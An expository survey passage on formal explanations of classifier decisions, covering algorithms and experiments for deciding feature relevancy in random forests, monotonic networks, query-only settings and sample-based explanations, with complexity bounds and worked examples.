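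Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva tested the general algorithm on random forests trained on 27 public datasets. For each dataset, they picked 200 instances at random, or all of them if there were fewer, and asked whether one randomly chosen feature per instance was relevant. The trees had a maximum depth of 4 to 6. Nine datasets had at most 16 features, and their forests had no more than 30 trees. The other 18 had 21.5 features on average and forests of 100 trees, which the researchers call a realistic size.

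A SAT solver also carried out the sufficiency tests. Some features were numerical, with infinitely many possible values, but a forest compares each one with only finitely many thresholds, so the test can treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds as one.

The researchers compared the loop with solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF). Unlike an ordinary SAT formula, a quantified one can require a condition to hold for all values of some variables, so it can express the whole relevancy question. That question is whether there is a set containing t such that every point that matches on the set has class c, but some point that matches on the set without t has another class. The loop instead splits this question into many smaller ones that an ordinary SAT solver can answer.

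On the nine smaller datasets, the loop took at most 0.05 seconds per query on average. The two QBF solvers, DepQBF and CAQE, averaged between 0.02 and 66.5 seconds, not counting queries that timed out. The gap was not always large, since DepQBF averaged 0.04 seconds or less on two of the easier datasets.

The methods differed much more clearly on the forests with 100 trees. The researchers allowed 20 minutes per query and five hours per dataset. DepQBF attempted only 15 to 23 queries per dataset, and 14 or 15 of those timed out. CAQE attempted as many as 72 queries on one dataset, but at least 12 timed out on every dataset. Neither solver answered any queries on the texture dataset. The loop did not time out on any dataset.

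Formula size may explain part of the difference. The QBF encoding includes two copies of the forest, one for the set with t and one for the set without it, while the SAT encoding for the loop needs only one. The researchers ran both QBF solvers with their default settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. A second QBF encoding, which they tried on the smaller datasets, was still at least ten times slower than the loop.

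For the larger forests, the loop took between 0.1 and 6.9 seconds on average when the answer was yes, and between 0.1 and 62 seconds when it was no. These averages are for seven of the 18 datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Queries answered yes | Size of minimal set found | Rounds for yes | Rounds for no | Seconds for yes | Seconds for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann_thyroid | 21 | 26% | 6 | 33 | 75 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
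| allbp | 29 | 47% | 4 | 65 | 261 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| kr_vs_kp | 36 | 71% | 11 | 285 | 11,261 | 0.6 | 20.5 |
| appendicitis | 7 | 97% | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| texture | 40 | 97% | 23 | 210 | 5,522 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 98% | 19 | 1,272 | 232 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| vowel | 13 | 98% | 9 | 19 | 56 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The loop ran far fewer rounds than the worst case. In kr_vs_kp, each feature belongs to more than 34 billion sets, but the loop took only about 11,000 rounds on average to show that a feature was irrelevant.

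The algorithm usually took more rounds to answer "no" than "yes", because it can answer "yes" once it finds a single witness but must rule out every set before answering "no". The ionosphere dataset was an exception, but 98% of its queries were answered "yes", so its averages for "no" come from only about four queries. The 62-second average for "no" on texture comes from about six.

The time per round also varied a lot. A "no" took about 2 milliseconds per round in kr_vs_kp and about 100 milliseconds in vowel, where the forest had more than four times as many nodes and 11 classes instead of 2. The number of features alone is therefore a poor predictor of running time.

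In at least five datasets, including kr_vs_kp, some of the queries answered "no" were about features that no tree in the forest tests. A quick search through the trees would have been enough to show that these features can't be relevant. The reported averages don't separate these easy cases from the harder ones.

The share of relevant features ranged from 26% in the ann_thyroid dataset to 99% in pendigits. In allbp, a minimal sufficient set had about 4 features on average, but 47% of the randomly chosen features were relevant, which suggests that about 14 of the 29 features are relevant. Someone who sees only one minimal set would therefore miss most of them. In pendigits, nearly every feature is relevant, so users learn very little from finding out that a particular feature is.

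An auditor interested in one sensitive feature needs only one run of the algorithm. Finding all the relevant features takes more runs, though usually fewer than one per feature, because every feature in a minimal sufficient set is relevant. In texture, one successful run would show that about 23 of the 40 features are relevant. Later runs can also reuse all the clauses from step 2, since these exclude only sets that are not sufficient, whichever feature is being tested. A clause from step 4, which forbids a group of features from appearing together, remains valid for a new target feature only if the target is not in the group.

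### Experiments on monotonic networks

Huang, Cooper and colleagues tested the monotonic version on Deep Lattice Networks, a type of neural network that can be built to be monotonic. They trained one network on each of five public datasets and asked 200 randomly chosen questions about each. They knew of no earlier method to compare it with.

The answer was yes for 35% to 74% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the slowest question took 40.4 seconds. The loop called the SAT solver between 13 and 65 times on average, and never more than 291 times.

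Running the network took over 97% of the time and the SAT solver almost none, even though the slowest dataset averaged only 98 calls to the network's prediction function. (One call can evaluate several points, which is probably why this is fewer than two calls per round.) The tested networks were small. With a larger network, or a commercial service that charges for each prediction, queries would account for most of the time or money spent. Shorter clauses might then reduce the number of rounds, but shortening them also takes queries, so Huang, Cooper and colleagues left the clauses long here too.

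### Models outside the tests

The general algorithm works in principle for any classifier that can be described in logic, but random forests are the only non-monotonic family in these experiments. The two papers don't test the loop on boosted trees or ordinary neural networks. A sufficiency test could be much slower for these models than for a forest, and the loop may need thousands of tests to answer one question.

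All the experiments also used tabular data, and none of the random-forest datasets had more than 40 features, while even a small image has hundreds of pixels. The loop tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but nothing guarantees that this will continue for larger inputs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes observe that researchers usually study relevancy for simple models, such as decision trees, because the problem is hard in general.

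In a 2024 lecture, Marques-Silva, one of the algorithm's inventors, considered the standard question of whether logic-based explanation, the wider approach that includes this algorithm, can handle some highly complex machine-learning model. On his slide he wrote, "Most likely answer: No!" He then asked whether people should use a model in high-risk settings if they can't explain it rigorously, and compared doing so to flying with an airline whose planes crash on about 1% of flights.

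## What can be decided by querying the model alone?

The algorithm in the previous section relies on a sufficiency test, which for most models requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the resulting classes can still decide exactly whether a categorical feature is necessary. They can also often find a useful feature within a few queries, but relevancy is much harder for them to decide.

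### Necessary features

As shown earlier, a feature t is necessary for an instance v exactly when at least one change to t alone changes the class. Capdevielle and Cifuentes test this with one query for each alternative value of t, so a binary feature takes one query and a region feature with ten possible values takes nine. Finding all the necessary features among m binary ones takes m queries, however complicated the model is.

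At (1,1,0,1) in the majority example, changing feature 1 or feature 2 gives class 0, while changing feature 3 or feature 4 leaves the class at 1. Features 1 and 2 are therefore necessary, and so relevant. At (1,1,1,1), changing any single feature leaves the class at 1, so no feature is necessary, but these four queries don't show which features are relevant.

A continuous feature such as income has infinitely many alternative values. Finding one that changes the class still proves the feature necessary, but no number of unchanged answers proves it unnecessary, because the class might change only in a narrow range between two tested values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their bound "useless" for numerical features. For models that only compare features with thresholds, such as decision trees, one query per interval between neighbouring thresholds is enough. However, the tester has to know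 the thresholds, and queries alone don't reveal them with certainty.

### Useful features

To find a useful feature, we can start from two inputs, a and b, with different classes. We make a new input by copying a and changing half of the features on which a and b differ to their values in b. Since a and b have different classes, the new input's class must differ from at least one of theirs. We keep the new input and one whose class differs from its own, then repeat with this pair, which differs on only about half as many features. Once the two inputs differ on a single feature, changing that feature alone changes the class, so it is useful.

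Each round takes one query, so a pair that differs on all m features needs about log₂(m) queries, or 10 for a model with 1,000 features. The search also works for continuous features because it only uses values that already occur in a or b.

In the majority example, (1,1,1,1) has class 1 and (0,0,0,0) has class 0. Changing features 1 and 2 in the first point gives (0,0,1,1), which has class 0, so we keep (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,1,1). Changing only feature 1 in (1,1,1,1) gives (0,1,1,1), which has class 1. The points (0,1,1,1) and (0,0,1,1) have different classes and differ only on feature 2, so two queries have shown that feature 2 is useful. They also show that it is necessary at these two points, but not that it is relevant at (1,1,1,1), where the search began.

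The search is fast only once we have two inputs with different classes. A file of past decisions usually contains such a pair. Without a pair, finding the second class could take a very long time, because a model may return it for only one input.

The binary search comes from learning theory, where asking for the class of a chosen input is called a "membership query". Guijarro, Tarui and Tsukiji, among others, have studied how to find relevant variables with such queries. The term "relevant variable" is confusing here, because in learning theory it means a useful feature.

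*Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) describes the binary search as folklore and repeats it to find every useful feature. To find a new one, an algorithm can look for two inputs that have different classes but agree on all the features found so far. If the model is equivalent to a decision tree of depth d, the paper's algorithm needs 2^(2d+O(log² d))·log m queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the depth, but only logarithmically with the number of features, m.

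A related problem is to test whether a model is a k-junta, meaning that it has at most k useful features. With high probability, a junta tester must accept every k-junta and reject any model that differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (Chen, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) credits Blais with a tester that needs on the order of k log k + k/ε queries, however many features the model has. The paper proves that a tester that must choose all its queries in advance needs about k^(3/2)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

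Junta testers are this fast because they can ignore rare exceptions. A model that returns class 0 everywhere except at one point uses all its features, since changing any one of them at that point changes the class. But it differs from a constant model at only one input, so a tester may accept it as having no useful features. Blais's tester also weights all possible inputs equally. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) gives a tester that works for any distribution of inputs with about k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors. This suits cases where real inputs cover only a small part of the feature space.

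Knowing which features are useful can make relevancy much easier to decide. Suppose a model has 100 binary features and we know 90 of them are not useful. Those 90 are irrelevant to every prediction, so we can leave them at their values in v. Trying every combination of the other ten takes 1,024 queries and decides relevancy for all of them. But we can't use a junta tester to rule out the 90 features, since a feature that matters only in rare cases may still be relevant.

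### One exception can make a feature relevant

To decide relevancy by queries for an arbitrary model, an algorithm may have to try about half of all possible inputs.

Consider a model with four binary features that returns class 0 at (0,0,0,1) and class 1 everywhere else. The class of the instance (1,1,1,1) changes only if features 1, 2 and 3 all change, so {1,2,3} is the only minimal contrastive set and feature 4 is irrelevant.

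Suppose the model also returns class 0 at (1,0,1,0). Changing features 2 and 4 together then changes the class, but changing either alone does not, so {2,4} is a minimal contrastive set and feature 4 is relevant. Feature 4 would also be relevant if the second exception were at any other point where x4 = 0, except (0,0,0,0). Reaching (0,0,0,0) means changing all four features, and changing the first three is already enough to change the class.

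A single exception at any of seven points would therefore make feature 4 relevant. An algorithm that skips one of these points can't rule out an exception there, so it can't safely report that feature 4 is irrelevant.

The same construction works for any number m of binary features. The first exception differs from v on every feature except t, and a second exception at any of 2^(m−1) − 1 points would make t relevant. Ruling out t can therefore take at least that many queries, about half the number needed to query every input. For 20 features, that is 524,287 queries.

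The first exception is needed because the definition of a classifier excludes models that always return the same class. Without that condition, the argument could start from a constant model and would be simpler. The exception lowers the bound by only one query.

Randomizing the algorithm doesn't help much either. If it may give the wrong answer with a probability of up to one third, it still needs at least a third as many queries, because the exception could be at any of these points and the algorithm needs a reasonable chance of querying it.

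These models are artificial, and a bank's classifier is unlikely to look like them, but an algorithm that is guaranteed to be correct for every model has to handle them. Doing better requires either a further assumption about the model, such as monotonicity, or accepting a weaker answer.

### Searching near the instance

An algorithm can get a weaker answer by querying every input that differs from v on at most k features. Whenever the class changes, it records which features differ. It then discards every recorded set that contains another recorded set. The remaining sets are exactly the minimal contrastive sets with at most k features, because the search would also have found any smaller contrastive set inside one of them.

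By duality, every feature in these sets is relevant. With k = 1, the search is the same as the necessity test. The number of queries for binary features grows quickly with k:

| Changes allowed (k) | Queries for 20 features | Queries for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 166,750 |
| 4 | 6,195 | 4,087,975 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 79,375,495 |

For 20 binary features and k = 3, this search takes 1,350 queries, compared with about a million possible inputs. If each feature had five possible values, it would take 76,080 queries.

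A "yes" from this search is a proof that others can easily check. If three binary features form a minimal contrastive set, a checker can confirm it with one query that changes all three features and six that change only one or two of them. A "no" means only that the feature is in no minimal contrastive set of size k or less, so it could still be in a larger one.

Sometimes the search can also prove that a feature is irrelevant. At (1,1,1,1) in the majority example, changing any single feature leaves the class at 1. Of the six pairs, only {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} change the class, so features 1, 2 and 3 are relevant. Every set of three or four features contains one of these pairs, so no larger set can be minimal. These ten queries therefore prove that feature 4 is irrelevant.

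The search does badly when many features must change before the prediction does. In a majority vote over 31 binary features that are all 1, the class changes only if at least 16 of them change. Searching up to k = 15 would take more than a billion queries and find no relevant features, although all 31 are relevant.

Searching up to k changes is always enough if every instance of the model has a sufficient set with at most k features. To see why, let Y be a minimal contrastive set, and let y be a point that differs from v only on Y and has another class. Since Y is minimal, undoing any one of the changes brings back class c. Each feature in Y is therefore necessary at y, so every sufficient set for y contains all of Y. Since at least one of those sufficient sets has at most k features, Y also has at most k.

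In the majority example, two of the first three features always agree with the majority, and fixing those two guarantees the class. So every instance has a sufficient set of size 2, and searching up to two changes decides relevancy for every feature at every instance. The models with one or two exceptions don't satisfy the condition for any small k, because guaranteeing the class at an isolated exception requires fixing all the features. But queries alone can't confirm the condition for an unknown model, so the user must already know or assume that it holds.

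### Finding one small sufficient set

Some theorists call a sufficient set of features a certificate, and they look for one small certificate instead of deciding whether a chosen feature is relevant. If the certificate is minimal, every feature in it is relevant, so finding one identifies at least some of the relevant features.

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm for any model with binary features and two classes. Among the points that match v on the returned set, the model may assign up to a share ε to a different class from v, and for a share δ of instances there is no guarantee. For the remaining instances, the number of queries and the size of the set are both polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of the smallest sufficient set. The number of queries also depends polynomially on the number of features, but the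 size of the set does not.

The algorithm adds features one at a time, fixing each at its value in v. At each step, it chooses the feature that, if fixed, would make the class most stable against random noise in the inputs.

Noise helps find relevant features in cases where a more obvious method fails. Suppose a model returns class 1 exactly when two particular features differ. Fixing only one of them leaves the two classes equally likely. Anchors adds the feature that most increases the share of points with class c, so it can't distinguish these two features from the rest and may add every irrelevant feature first. Now suppose each feature has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random value. The class then changes 9.5% of the time, but only 5% of the time if we fix one of the two features. Fixing any other feature leaves the rate at 9.5%.

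The guarantee has serious limits. Both errors are calculated assuming that all inputs are equally likely, which Blanc and colleagues name as the main limitation. The polynomials are also very large. Multiplying out the bounds in the proof gives a factor of 1/ε³⁰ in the size of the set. For an error of 10%, this factor is 10³⁰, far more than the number of features in any real model. The algorithm may do much better than this bound in practice.

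An algorithm that allows errors also cannot reliably identify which features are relevant. In the earlier example with 21 features, feature 1 alone secures the class at all but one of about a million points, so an algorithm that allows even a tiny error can stop there, although the other 20 features are also relevant.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, remove both kinds of error. They assume that every instance has a sufficient set of at most k features and ask for such a set for any given instance. For arbitrary models, they prove that this takes at least on the order of 2^k + k log m queries. The reason is again a hidden exception, since a model might return class 1 only when k unknown features have particular values. A query then has only a 1 in 2^k chance of finding class 1, and until one does, the algorithm learns almost nothing about which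 features matter.

The algorithm for arbitrary models collects random inputs with their classes and lists every set of k features. It discards a set if some collected input agrees with v on those features but has a different class. It never discards a sufficient set, and with enough inputs, it probably discards all the others.

Blanc and colleagues state that on the order of 2^k·k·log m random inputs are enough, but their proof appears to leave out a factor of 2^k. A random input can rule out a set only if it agrees with the instance v on all k features in the set. Suppose a model returns class 1 exactly when x1 = 0, so k = 1, and every feature of v is 1. The set {2} is not sufficient, but only inputs with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 rule it out. These are a quarter of all inputs, while the proof requires at least half. With the missing factor, the argument supports a bound of 4^k·k·log m. For 20 features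 and k = 3, a 99% chance of success then takes about 740 random inputs rather than about 90.

Under the same assumption, the search near the instance takes 1,350 queries and decides relevancy for all 20 features with no chance of error. The random inputs give only one sufficient set, which might not be minimal. With hundreds of features, though, the random method needs far fewer queries, because its query count grows with the logarithm of m instead of with m^k.

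Monotonic classifiers require far fewer queries. An older method by Angluin drops features one at a time and takes m queries. A method by Blanc and colleagues takes on the order of k⁸ log m, which is fewer only when m is very large, since k⁸ is already 390,625 when k = 5. *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions* (Gupta and Manoj, 2022) reduces this to the order of k log m, the best possible up to a constant factor, by using binary search to find each feature of a minimal sufficient set.

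The set has at most k features, where k is the bound for the model's worst instance. A particular instance may have a smaller set, but Gupta and Manoj show that finding it can require half as many queries as there are sets of that size. With 30 features and a smallest set of 15, this is more than 77 million queries.

When a model isn't monotonic, a minimal sufficient set can be much larger than k. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites models with m features where every instance has a sufficient set of about log m features, but some instance also has a minimal one that contains a fixed fraction of all m. Dropping features one at a time can therefore end with a very long explanation even though a short one exists.

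Their own algorithm avoids this, but it needs a SAT solver and a description of the model as a logical circuit. It returns a sufficient set of size at most on the order of k⁵. To choose which features to fix, it estimates how often changing each feature changes the class, drawing half of its inputs from each class. If one class is very rare, random queries may never find an example of it, but a SAT solver can find one using the circuit.

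## What can be decided from a sample of the model's predictions?

An outside auditor may have only a file of past decisions and no way to submit new inputs. The file doesn't show what the model would do with other inputs, so the auditor has to ask a weaker question that they can answer from the file.

Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), get to this weaker question by changing one part of the definition of sufficiency. A set of features is sufficient in the sample if every row that agrees with the instance v on those features has class c. This is the ordinary definition with an artificial rule that only the sampled points can occur, so monotonicity and duality still hold. A feature is relevant in the sample if it belongs to at least one minimal set that is sufficient in the sample. (Papers abbreviate these minimal sets as d-AXp or sbAXp.)

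Cooper and Amgoud consider a model with four binary features that returns class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are both 1. At (1,1,1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {3,4}, so all four features are relevant. In their six-row sample, every row with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1, so feature 1 is sufficient on its own. The minimal sets are then {1} and {3,4}, and feature 2 looks irrelevant. This is the opposite of the error in the first section, where a feature that the model ignores looked relevant.

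### Finding the relevant features in a table

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* gives an algorithm that decides relevancy for every feature at once:

1. Discard all rows with class c.
2. For each remaining row, list the features on which it differs from v.
3. Discard every list that contains another list.

The lists that remain are the minimal contrastive sets of the sample. By duality, a feature is relevant in the sample if it is in at least one of these sets, and necessary if it is the only feature in one of them. The previous section's search near the instance works the same way, except that it generates its own rows by querying the model.

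The paper's example is a dataset with seven rows and four binary features. The instance is (1,1,1,1), with class 1.

| Row | Class | Differs from the instance on |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 1, 2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 1, 4 |
| (1,0,0,0) | 1 | discarded |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | discarded |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 | discarded |

The first two lists contain {1,2}, so only {1,2} and {1,4} remain. Features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant in the sample, feature 3 is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary. The minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2,4}.

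The paper then adds the other nine points, so the table covers the whole feature space. The minimal contrastive sets become {2} and {1,4}, and the minimal sufficient sets become {1,2} and {2,4}. The same three features are relevant, but feature 1 is no longer sufficient alone, and feature 2 is now necessary.

### What the algorithms cost

For a table with m features and n rows, listing the differences takes O(mn) steps. Discarding any list that contains another list takes O(mn²) steps, since the algorithm may have to compare every pair of lists. Once it has the minimal contrastive sets, checking whether a feature is relevant takes O(n) steps.

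Relevancy is much easier to decide for a sample than for a model because the table lists all the counterexamples. There are never more minimal contrastive sets than rows, but there can be far more minimal sufficient sets. Suppose there are 20 counterexamples, the first differing from the instance only on features 1 and 2, the second only on features 3 and 4, and so on up to features 39 and 40. A minimal sufficient set then has to include exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million.

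Some questions can be answered without finding all the minimal contrastive sets. A feature is necessary in the sample if some row of another class differs from the instance on that feature alone, which can be checked in one pass through the table. Relevance can be tested with the lists of features on which rows of another class differ from the instance. A feature t is relevant if some list contains t and no list without t is a subset of it. Such a list is the contrastive version of a witness. Checking each list takes one pass, and the search can stop at the first witness, but showing that t is not relevant requires checking every list that contains t.

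Finding one minimal sufficient set takes O(mn) time. The algorithm drops features one at a time, as in the second section, but instead of running the sufficiency test, it counts how many features from each list are still in the set. Removing a feature lowers the count for every list that contains it. If a count reaches zero, the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counts.

In the seven-row example, the counters for {1,2} and {1,4} both start at 2. Removing feature 1 lowers both to 1. Removing feature 2 would then lower the first counter to 0, and removing feature 4 would lower the second to 0, so both features stay. Feature 3 is in neither set and can be removed, which leaves {2,4}. An earlier method by Cooper and Amgoud rechecks the whole table after each removal and takes O(m²n) steps, up to 100 times as many for 100 features.

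Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. It is a version of the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together include every element of a collection. Here the elements are the rows of other classes, and each feature covers the rows that differ from the instance on that feature. In practice, the researchers use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the required conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can. For each row of another class, the solver must choose at least one feature on which that row differs from the instance, and it leaves out as many features as possible.

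Much of this is older than explainable AI. Rough set theory (Pawlak, 1982), logical analysis of data (Crama, Hammer and Ibaraki, 1988) and testor theory all study which columns of a table are enough to distinguish its classes. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithms for minimal contrastive sets have equivalents in these fields. It claims that its complexity results and its algorithms for finding one minimal sufficient set or a smallest sufficient set are new.

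### Experiments on 30 datasets

The researchers tested their algorithms on 30 real datasets with 10 to 250 features and from 1,000 to more than a million rows. They explained ten random instances from each dataset and averaged the times. These are the times for the slowest dataset on each task:

| Task | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Find one minimal contrastive set | 16.3 seconds |
| Find all minimal contrastive sets | 31,176 seconds |
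| Find one minimal sufficient set | 71.3 seconds |
| Find a smallest sufficient set | 66.8 seconds |
| Find 10,000 minimal sufficient sets | 139.2 seconds |
| Decide relevancy and necessity | 1.12 seconds |

The last four times do not include finding the minimal contrastive sets, which the researchers measured separately. An auditor who starts with only the table must find those sets first. This took more than eight and a half hours on the slowest dataset, but only seven of the 30 datasets took more than 250 seconds. Although finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, in these experiments it took about as long as finding any minimal one.

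These experiments measure only speed. They compute explanations for the datasets themselves instead of for a model's predictions, and they don't compare the results with relevancy over the whole feature space.

### How the answer changes as the sample grows

A new row can make an irrelevant feature relevant, and another can reverse this. Both happen if we add two of the missing points to the seven-row dataset:

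| Row added | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {1,2}, {1,4} | {1}, {2,4} | 1, 2, 4 |
| (1,0,0,1), class 0 | {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (1,0,1,1), class 0 | {2}, {1,4} | {1,2}, {2,4} | 1, 2, 4 |

The first new row differs from the instance on features 2 and 3. Neither existing set is inside {2,3}, so it is a new minimal contrastive set, and feature 3 becomes relevant. The second new row differs only on feature 2. Its set {2} is inside both {1,2} and {2,3}, so those two are no longer minimal, and feature 3 is irrelevant again. The remaining seven points change nothing.

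Some conclusions still hold when new rows are added, as long as the classes in the table are the model's own predictions. If a set of features is not sufficient in the sample, it isn't sufficient for the model either, because the counterexample in the sample is also a counterexample for the model. If a row of another class differs from the instance on only one feature, that feature is necessary for the model. If the row differs on several features, those features form a contrastive set for the model, so at least one of them is relevant, but the row doesn't show which.

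None of this follows if the classes come from training data, which records actual outcomes rather than the model's predictions. Suppose two loan applicants differ only in their region, and one repaid while the other defaulted. The model may still predict repayment for both, and then the two rows don't show that region is necessary to either prediction. Training data can also contain two identical rows with different classes. If one of them is the instance being explained, no set of features, including the full set, is sufficient in the sample.

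A verdict of "irrelevant" is usually provisional, and so is a verdict of "relevant" that depends on a set of two or more features. The algorithm discards all rows with class c, so its verdicts are correct for a model that returns class c everywhere except at the table's rows of other classes. The real model probably returns other classes at many points outside the table.

With many features, this can make the results useless. Suppose a model has 40 binary features and simply returns the value of feature 1. The instance has every feature equal to 1, so only feature 1 is relevant. The sample is 1,000 random rows with class 0. Each row's list of differences from the instance contains feature 1 and about half of the other features. The chance that a given list contains every feature in another given list is (3/4)³⁹, or about 1 in 75,000. We would therefore expect this in only about 13 of the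 roughly one million ordered pairs, so nearly all of the 1,000 lists are minimal. Each of the other 39 features is in about half of the minimal lists, so all 39 look relevant even though the model ignores them.

One row that differs from the instance on feature 1 alone would correct this, because its list of differing features, {1}, is contained in all the other lists. But a random class-0 row has only about a 1 in 550 billion chance of being that row. An auditor who can choose which rows to collect should therefore look for ones that are very similar to the instance but that the model put in a different class.

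### Continuous features

The algorithm treats two values as different unless they are exactly equal. This makes sense for a region or a yes/no answer, but not for an income, where 41,250 and 41,251 would count as different.

If every feature is continuous, almost every row differs from the instance on all of them, so the only minimal contrastive set is the full set of features. Each feature is sufficient on its own because no other row shares its value. Every feature is therefore relevant and, if there are at least two, none is necessary. We would get the same result for any model. If only some features are continuous, each of those still looks relevant, because almost every row differs from the instance on it.

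*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* notes that other definitions of "different" are possible and suggests discretisation, which divides a continuous feature into ranges. But its experiments used exact equality, even though some datasets had real-valued features.

Discretisation also changes what it means to hold a feature fixed. If one range covers incomes from 30,000 to 60,000, holding income fixed means keeping it in that range, which is a weaker condition than keeping it at 41,250. A feature that looks relevant with one choice of ranges may look irrelevant with another. Wide ranges can also hide the cause of a decision. If the model approves an applicant who earns 58,000 and rejects an otherwise identical one who earns 31,000, the two rows become the same after discretisation but keep different classes, so no set of features can be sufficient for either. Very narrow ranges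 bring back the problem with exact equality.

A model's output can also be continuous, such as a price. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* handles this by replacing "has the same class" with "has an output within δ of the original". The user chooses δ by deciding how large a change in the output matters. The inputs still need a definition of "different".

### Explanations that contradict each other

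Relevancy in a sample depends on minimal sufficient sets, which can contradict each other. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, assuming a model that classifies all of them correctly. A minimal explanation for why an antelope is a mammal is that it gives milk, since every animal in the dataset that gives milk is a mammal. A minimal explanation for why a crow is a bird is that it has feathers. But the feature space includes an animal that gives milk and has feathers, which the first explanation would make a mammal and the second a bird.

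Amgoud and colleagues study which properties a method for explaining predictions from a sample can have at the same time. They list ten, including these eight:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Explanations use only the instance's own feature values. |
| Validity | No row that fits an explanation has a different class. |
| Success | Every instance has at least one explanation. |
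| Irreducibility | If any feature is dropped from an explanation, some row of another class fits it. |
| Coherence | No possible input fits explanations for two different classes. |
| Completeness | The method returns every valid explanation. |
| Monotonicity | Adding rows never removes an explanation. |
| Counter-monotonicity | Adding rows never creates an explanation. |

The other two are versions of irreducibility and completeness that look for counterexamples in the whole feature space instead of the sample.

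Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can have feasibility, success, irreducibility and coherence together. Their proof needs only three rows with two binary features: (0,1) with class 0, (1,0) with class 1, and (0,0) with class 2. In this sample, x2 = 1 guarantees class 0, but x1 = 0 does not, because the third row also has that value. So x2 = 1 is the only irreducible explanation for the first row. By the same reasoning, x1 = 1 is the only one for the second row. The point (1,1) fits both explanations, which are for different classes, so they are not coherent.

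They also prove that a method that satisfies feasibility, validity, success and irreducibility can be neither monotonic nor counter-monotonic. The seven-row dataset shows why, since adding (1,0,0,1) removed {1} from the minimal sufficient sets and created {1,2}. A different algorithm for minimal sufficient sets could not avoid this instability.

Amgoud and colleagues would rather give up irreducibility than coherence, because they want to avoid erroneous explanations and because laws may require that everyone gets an explanation. But relevancy needs irreducibility. The full set of features is always sufficient, so if explanations didn't have to be minimal, every feature would belong to one and so be relevant.

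One of the coherent methods keeps only the explanations that don't conflict with any other valid explanation in the sample. For the antelope, it produces an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, and removing any of the 14 would create a conflict. Someone who used these explanations to decide relevancy would find that almost every feature is relevant.

Another coherent method fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that agrees with the original on every row. It then explains the tree's predictions over the whole feature space, which takes polynomial time. For the zoo dataset, this gives short explanations, such as that the antelope gives milk, and that the crow has feathers but doesn't give milk.

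These explanations are coherent because they all describe one tree, but that tree's predictions may differ from the model's outside the sample. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* reports a tree for the seven-row dataset that tests only feature 1, so only feature 1 is relevant to the tree's prediction at (1,1,1,1). In the complete table, features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant, and feature 2 is the only necessary one. The tree's explanations therefore omit feature 2, while the sample-based method at least finds it relevant.

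### Allowing some exceptions

A strict sufficiency test rejects a set of features if a single row contradicts it, however many other rows support it. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* instead uses a solver to find a set of at most k features that makes as few errors as possible on the sample. The set defines a rule that predicts class c for rows that match the instance on these features, and the other class for all other rows. The rule makes an error when a matching row has the other class or when a row that doesn't match has class c.

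The second kind of error is irrelevant to sufficiency, but it can change which features the solver returns. Suppose the sample contains all 16 points of the majority example, the instance is (1,1,1,1) and k = 2. The rule based on {1,2} makes four errors, all of them class-1 points that don't match. The rule based on feature 1 alone also makes four errors, two of each kind. The solver could return either, although only {1,2} is sufficient.

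The researchers also tried a smaller encoding, SAT, that counts only matching rows with the wrong class. In the majority example, this version would reject feature 1 alone, but it could return {1,2}, {1,3} or {2,3}. With k = 3, it could also return {1,2,4}, since an extra feature never adds an error of this kind. So neither version proves that the features it returns are relevant.

They tested both versions on neural networks trained on 25 datasets, with 1,000 sampled inputs and at most five features per explanation. The reported error is the share of matching inputs that the network classifies differently from the instance. The full version had an error below 20% on 20 of the datasets, and a lower error than Anchors on all 25. The SAT version was usually much faster but less precise. It was probably less precise because only about one in 32 random binary inputs matches on five given features,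 so a set of features can have no errors on the few matching inputs by luck. Counting both kinds of error favours rules that also fit the rest of the sample.

The comparison probably makes Anchors look worse than it is. Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a class other than the one the network had predicted, which the researchers say explains its poor results on some datasets. It also took less than a second per explanation, while the full version averaged the 60-second limit on 15 datasets.

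With enough random inputs, the solver's rule will probably make at most slightly more errors overall than the best possible rule of the same size. For five-feature rules over 60 binary features, with a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 4,800 inputs. This guarantee assumes that the solver finds the best rule for the sample, which it may not do before the time limit. It also limits the explanation's error only on average over instances, so a particular applicant's explanation could be much worse.

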